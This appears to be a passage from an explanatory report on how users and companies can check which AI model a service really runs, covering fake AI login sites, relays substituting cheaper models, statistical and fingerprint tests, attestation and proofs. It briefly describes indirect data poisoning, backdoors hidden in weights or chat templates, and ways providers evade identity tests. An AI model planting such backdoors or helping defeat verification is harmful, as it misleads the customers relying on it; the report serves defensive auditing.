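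Dataset owners can mark their data before publishing it so they can later check whether a model was trained on it. Bouaziz and colleagues did this with their indirect poisoning method. The owner adds text that teaches a harmless secret response, then prompts a model for it. If the model gives the response, its developer probably trained it on the dataset. This test can't show what other data the developer used.

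Open datasets allow much more thorough checks. Anyone can search FineWeb for a known poisoned page, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did, or train a model with and without it. But attackers can also study the same data and practise against the same filters, as Graf and colleagues note.

Anna can't do any of this with a commercial assistant, so she has to rely on what its developer says about the training data. Even a complete and accurate record would help her only if it described the model she is actually using.

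## How can a user tell which model is answering?

Anna's assistant displays a model's name, but whoever runs the service can put any name there. Suppose her company buys access to Claude Opus 5 from a reseller that charges less than Anthropic. Before relying on the answers, the company would need to know four things:

- whether the service is genuine or a fake that exists to steal passwords
- whether the model is Opus 5 or something cheaper under the same name
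- whether anyone has altered the model's weights
- whether a hidden prompt has changed how the model behaves

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised, or an altered version of it. The other problems can occur without it. For example, a fake site could pass questions to the real Claude to avoid suspicion, and an honest reseller could add its own system prompt to a genuine model.

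### Fake AI services

In October 2026 the Bosnian news site Mondo reported on research by the security company Island into a network of fake AI tools for advertisers. A fake ChatGPT offered reports on Google ads, a fake Gemini offered to manage clients' accounts, and fake versions of Claude and Perplexity offered to plan campaigns and analyse costs. Each site asked visitors to click "Connect" and log in with a Google, Meta, TikTok or Okta account.

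The click displayed a picture of a separate login window inside the attackers' page, including an address bar with a real address, such as accounts.google.com. While the victim typed a password, an attacker entered it on the real site, then used the fake window to ask for the victim's security code. The attackers then ran their own advertisements at the victim's expense or sold the account. They also worked quickly, putting up the site museads.ai on 16 September, just after Meta had introduced an agent named Muse.

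A genuine address doesn't guarantee safety either. Trend Micro, a security company, followed a malware campaign from April to June 2026 that began with fake download pages on GitLab's free hosting service. The attackers later moved to claude.ai itself, where they publicly shared conversations containing instructions that would trick readers into infecting their own computers. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations.

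Impersonation seems to be common. Sophos, another security company, reviewed customer incidents from the year to June 2026 that were tagged as involving AI. It confirmed 34, and nearly all involved fake versions of AI sites or software. A successful prompt injection that nobody noticed wouldn't have been tagged. In February, *AiFrame* (Zargarov, 2026) described a set of browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and targeted 260,000 Chrome users.

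### Why asking the model doesn't work

If Anna asks her assistant what model it is, the provider can set the answer with one line in the system prompt, because models tend to adopt claims in their context. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three open models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Llama, made by Meta. All three became much less likely to identify themselves correctly, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt. Without a false prompt, the models could name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.

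Models also misidentify themselves when nobody is trying to deceive the user. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (27%) claimed to come from the wrong developer. Five claimed to be from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some making more than one false claim. The questions came from agents trying to extract system prompts, so ordinary users might get wrong answers less often. In *STEMMA* (2026), which tried to confuse models about their identity, most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

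Models probably misidentify themselves because of their training data. Developers often train models on other models' output, and the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. A model may therefore give the wrong name even if its provider is honest, and a dishonest provider can easily make its model give the name users expect.

### Comparing two sets of answers

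A better test is to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the two sets will differ even if the models are the same. The tester has to decide whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) formalized this test in *Model Equality Testing*.

The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and the trusted reference, then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the average similarity between answers within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the service's set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets:

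*MMD* = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, and *y* and *y*′ are two of the service's answers to it. The similarity *k* is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the MMD will be close to zero.

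Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and every answer is one word. The four reference answers are red, red, red and blue, and the service's four answers are red, blue, blue and blue. Three of the six pairs within each set match, so the average similarity within each set is 0.5. Of the 16 pairs that take one answer from each set, six match, so the average similarity between the sets is 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

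To find out whether 0.25 is large, the tester pools all eight answers and splits them into two new sets of four. There are 70 ways to do this, and 34 of them give an MMD of at least 0.25, so the *p*-value is 34/70, or 0.49. If the two sources behaved identically, a difference this large would still appear about half the time, so this result is not good evidence that they differ. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the *p*-value would be about 0.004, which is good evidence of a difference. Real tests have too many possible splits to try them all, so the software tries perhaps a thousand at random.

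In simulations with about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, this test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time (the median across the versions tested). It could also detect fine-tuning and nearly always detected a swap for a model from another family.

#### The audit of 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider). The endpoints came from nine companies that were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because Meta had published the models' weights, the team could run its own reference copies. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the reference copies' answers. All of the endpoints from the search company Perplexity failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

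A failed test doesn't show what the provider changed. Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, which suggests substitution. But they were also unusually similar to one another, so Perplexity may have been running the right model with a different randomness setting. The models and services have changed since the audit, so its results are weak evidence of what these companies serve today.

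### False alarms and evasion

Providers have many legitimate reasons to change how they run a model, and Gao and colleagues' test reacts to some very small changes. *AgentProv* (2026) found that adding a system message containing a single space made the test report a difference for three of five models, although the weights were the same. The paper also compared token counts for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that 44% didn't follow the model's official chat template (the file that specifies how to arrange messages and role tags in the context). Some of these endpoints added hidden system prompts.

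A test that detects hidden prompts is useful to a customer who cares about them, but it gives false alarms to one who is checking for a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test called IRIS that was meant to separate the two cases. IRIS flagged 78% of model substitutions and only 8% of small changes in randomness. But it also flagged 61% of changes in how much reasoning the same model did before answering, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean the model was replaced.

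*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, which a tester can use to check for a particular hidden prompt. The tester asks a model the same questions under the expected system prompt and under the service's actual one, then uses a shuffling test like the one above to see whether the answers differ in meaning. This can show that the service isn't using the expected prompt, but the tester has to know what that prompt says.

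A dishonest provider can also evade testing by substituting another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that used a compressed model for 20% of requests, and Gao and colleagues' test flagged it about as rarely as it flagged an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Some providers return the probability that the model assigned to each token, which gives a tester much more to compare. But the tester needs a reference copy of the model, and a provider can stop supplying the probabilities.

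### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a pattern of answers typical of one model, and it can be much cheaper to check than long passages of text. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and those options differ from model to model. The test needs 250 short requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced. However, changing a model's settings could shift its choices enough to make the test fail.

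*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies models by their answers to questions about obscure facts. Good models all give the same answer to an easy question, such as the capital of France, and no model answers consistently if the question is obscure enough. Some questions in between get the same answer from one model every time, sometimes a wrong one, and different answers from other models. A provider can't easily recognise these questions because they look ordinary and the tester can keep generating new ones.

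Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions they tested in which the replacement cost no more than the advertised model. They had no false alarms in 16 trials with the advertised model, or in 30 more with varied settings. But a false alarm rate of about 6% would still be consistent with those 46 trials, which matters if a detection leads to a public accusation. Testing an endpoint advertised as GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

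### Audits of unofficial resellers

Many people buy access to models through relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to a model hosted elsewhere. Relays may charge less than the developer, or sell in countries where the developer doesn't. Since the relay chooses where to send each request, it can save money by choosing a cheaper model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that offered indirect access to restricted models, and 187 research papers that had used them. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of these services in late 2025. Eleven (46%) failed a fingerprint test, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly. On six endpoints whose models the team knew, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest results and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test missed 19%.

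Two of the endpoints sold as GPT-5 had fingerprints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, which would be surprising for a model that small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests. Alternatively, the fingerprinting may have identified the wrong model, since it works by finding the closest match in a database. The evidence that an endpoint failed the test is therefore stronger than the evidence for which model replaced it.

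A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee good answers either. All three services seemed to be running the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. An identity test could easily miss this change, even though it would matter to a patient as much as a different model would.

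Fang and colleagues found a lower failure rate when they tested real relays. Seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model, and most of the seven were advertised as expensive commercial models.

#### Current models

The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The team chose questions that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each relay 25 such questions, five times each, and compared its scores with the official service's.

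Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence that cheap relays are worse. Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between price and lost accuracy. The worst result came from a cheap relay whose "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, counting refusals as wrong, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

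Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven had gained or lost a flag. Relays may have changed what they served, but random variation could explain some of these changes, and the team didn't measure how often the official service would fail a comparison with itself.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a relay is honest. Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. The test flagged 4% of the mixtures when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, 78% when Luna supplied half, and 100% when Luna supplied all of them. A relay could therefore send a quarter of its Astra traffic to Luna with little risk of failing the test.

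The audit also found possible signs of hidden prompts. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The relays could have added a long system prompt or inflated the count. At one relay, the team could confirm from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. Four relays also returned requests to use a tool even though the customer's instructions had disabled tools. The team screened 3,332 answers about code and software installation and found no malicious additions.

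### Signatures, attestation and proofs

Every test so far uses output to infer which model a provider is running. Stronger methods record or prove which model the provider ran, but they need someone else's cooperation.

A publisher can compute an integrity code for a model's weights file and sign the code with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can then check who signed it and whether it has changed. This takes almost no effort, but it works only for a file that the checker has. If a user sends questions to somebody else's server, a valid signature on a public file doesn't show that the server has loaded that file. A host that compresses the weights also creates a new file, which the original signature doesn't cover. An attacker may not even need to change the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites an attack that puts a backdoor in the chat template, which would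 leave a signature on the weights alone valid.

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model a server has loaded. A protected part of the processor computes a code from the software and weights as it loads them, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the code with a published one. Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on an Nvidia chip that supports this. Using the feature reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 3% with 64 requests at a time and about 15% with one. The main obstacle is that the provider has to offer attestation, and someone has to publish the correct codes for the model and the software around it. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

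Attestation describes one machine, so the customer also needs evidence that the answer came from that machine. A relay could show a valid attestation but send the request to a different machine, or change the answer on its way back. Wu and colleagues point to designs that prevent this by signing each response or tying the attestation to a particular request.

With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, the provider attaches a short piece of data to an answer that lets the customer check that the answer came from a particular calculation, without seeing the model's weights. *NanoZK* (2026) explains that the customer checks a code that stands for the weights against the announced model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the proof certifies only what its designers included, and it can keep some inputs secret. If the proof doesn't fix the whole context, a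 provider could add a hidden prompt and still produce a valid proof.

Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer are still far too slow for a chatbot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one such system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and found that it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method cuts the checking time to about 12 milliseconds, but it checks values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation.

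| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Who has to cooperate | How a provider could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test or fingerprint | The answers differ from a trusted reference | From under a cent to about a dollar | Nobody, if the tester has a reference | Substitute only some answers, or recognise the test |
| Signed weights | A file is the one its publisher signed | Almost nothing | The publisher | Run another file, or change the chat template |
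| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded particular software and weights | 3–15% of output speed in one test | The provider, the chip maker and the publisher | Send requests to another machine, or tamper with the chip |
| Cryptographic proof | An answer came from a specified calculation | Minutes per answer for a small model | The provider and the publisher | Leave a hidden prompt outside what the proof covers |

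All four methods check a model's identity, but an authentic model can still be unsafe. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the publisher will sign the backdoored weights and the chip will correctly attest to them. The stranger's email also works just as well on a genuine model as on one that a reseller has mislabelled, so a company that replaced its relay with a fully attested service would not fix the problems with Anna's inbox.

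### What different users can check

To help make sure she is using the real service, Anna can open it from a saved bookmark or the developer's own app, and check who published a browser extension before installing it. If a login window looks suspicious, she can try to drag it outside the browser, which won't work if the window is only part of a page. A password manager helps too, because it won't fill in her Google password on somebody else's site.

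A user can't usefully check the model itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that people who use commercial services usually get a fixed interface, with no control over the prompts or settings behind it. Comparing a few answers with those of another service would tell the user very little, just as four answers from each source were too few in the example with colours. If the user notices that the assistant has got worse, the cause could be a new model, a new system prompt or bad luck.

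Her company has more options. It can buy from the developer, or from a cloud company that documents where its models come from. If it has to use a relay, it can test the relay against the official service for less than a dollar. Because relays change and may treat obvious tests differently, it should repeat the test at irregular times, with new questions that resemble its ordinary work. It can also compare the relay's token counts with the official ones and program its software to reject any tool request it hasn't allowed, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

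But these comparisons work only if the official service runs the model it advertises. When a company buys a closed model directly from its developer, nobody outside the developer has a reference copy. The company can save today's answers to test for a change next month, but it can't tell whether it got the advertised model to begin with. For that it would need attestation, along with codes that someone other than the developer had checked.

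Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can check much more. They can verify the publisher's signature on the weights, compare the chat template with the official one, and read every system prompt, because they write it themselves. They can also use their copy as a trusted reference to test other companies that host the same model. *DiFR* (2025) describes an especially sensitive test. The host and the tester agree on the starting number for the random choices, so the tester's copy should choose almost exactly the same tokens as the host's. In the paper's tests, about 300 tokens were enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly. The host's customers can also use the test if they run the model themselves or trust somebody who does.
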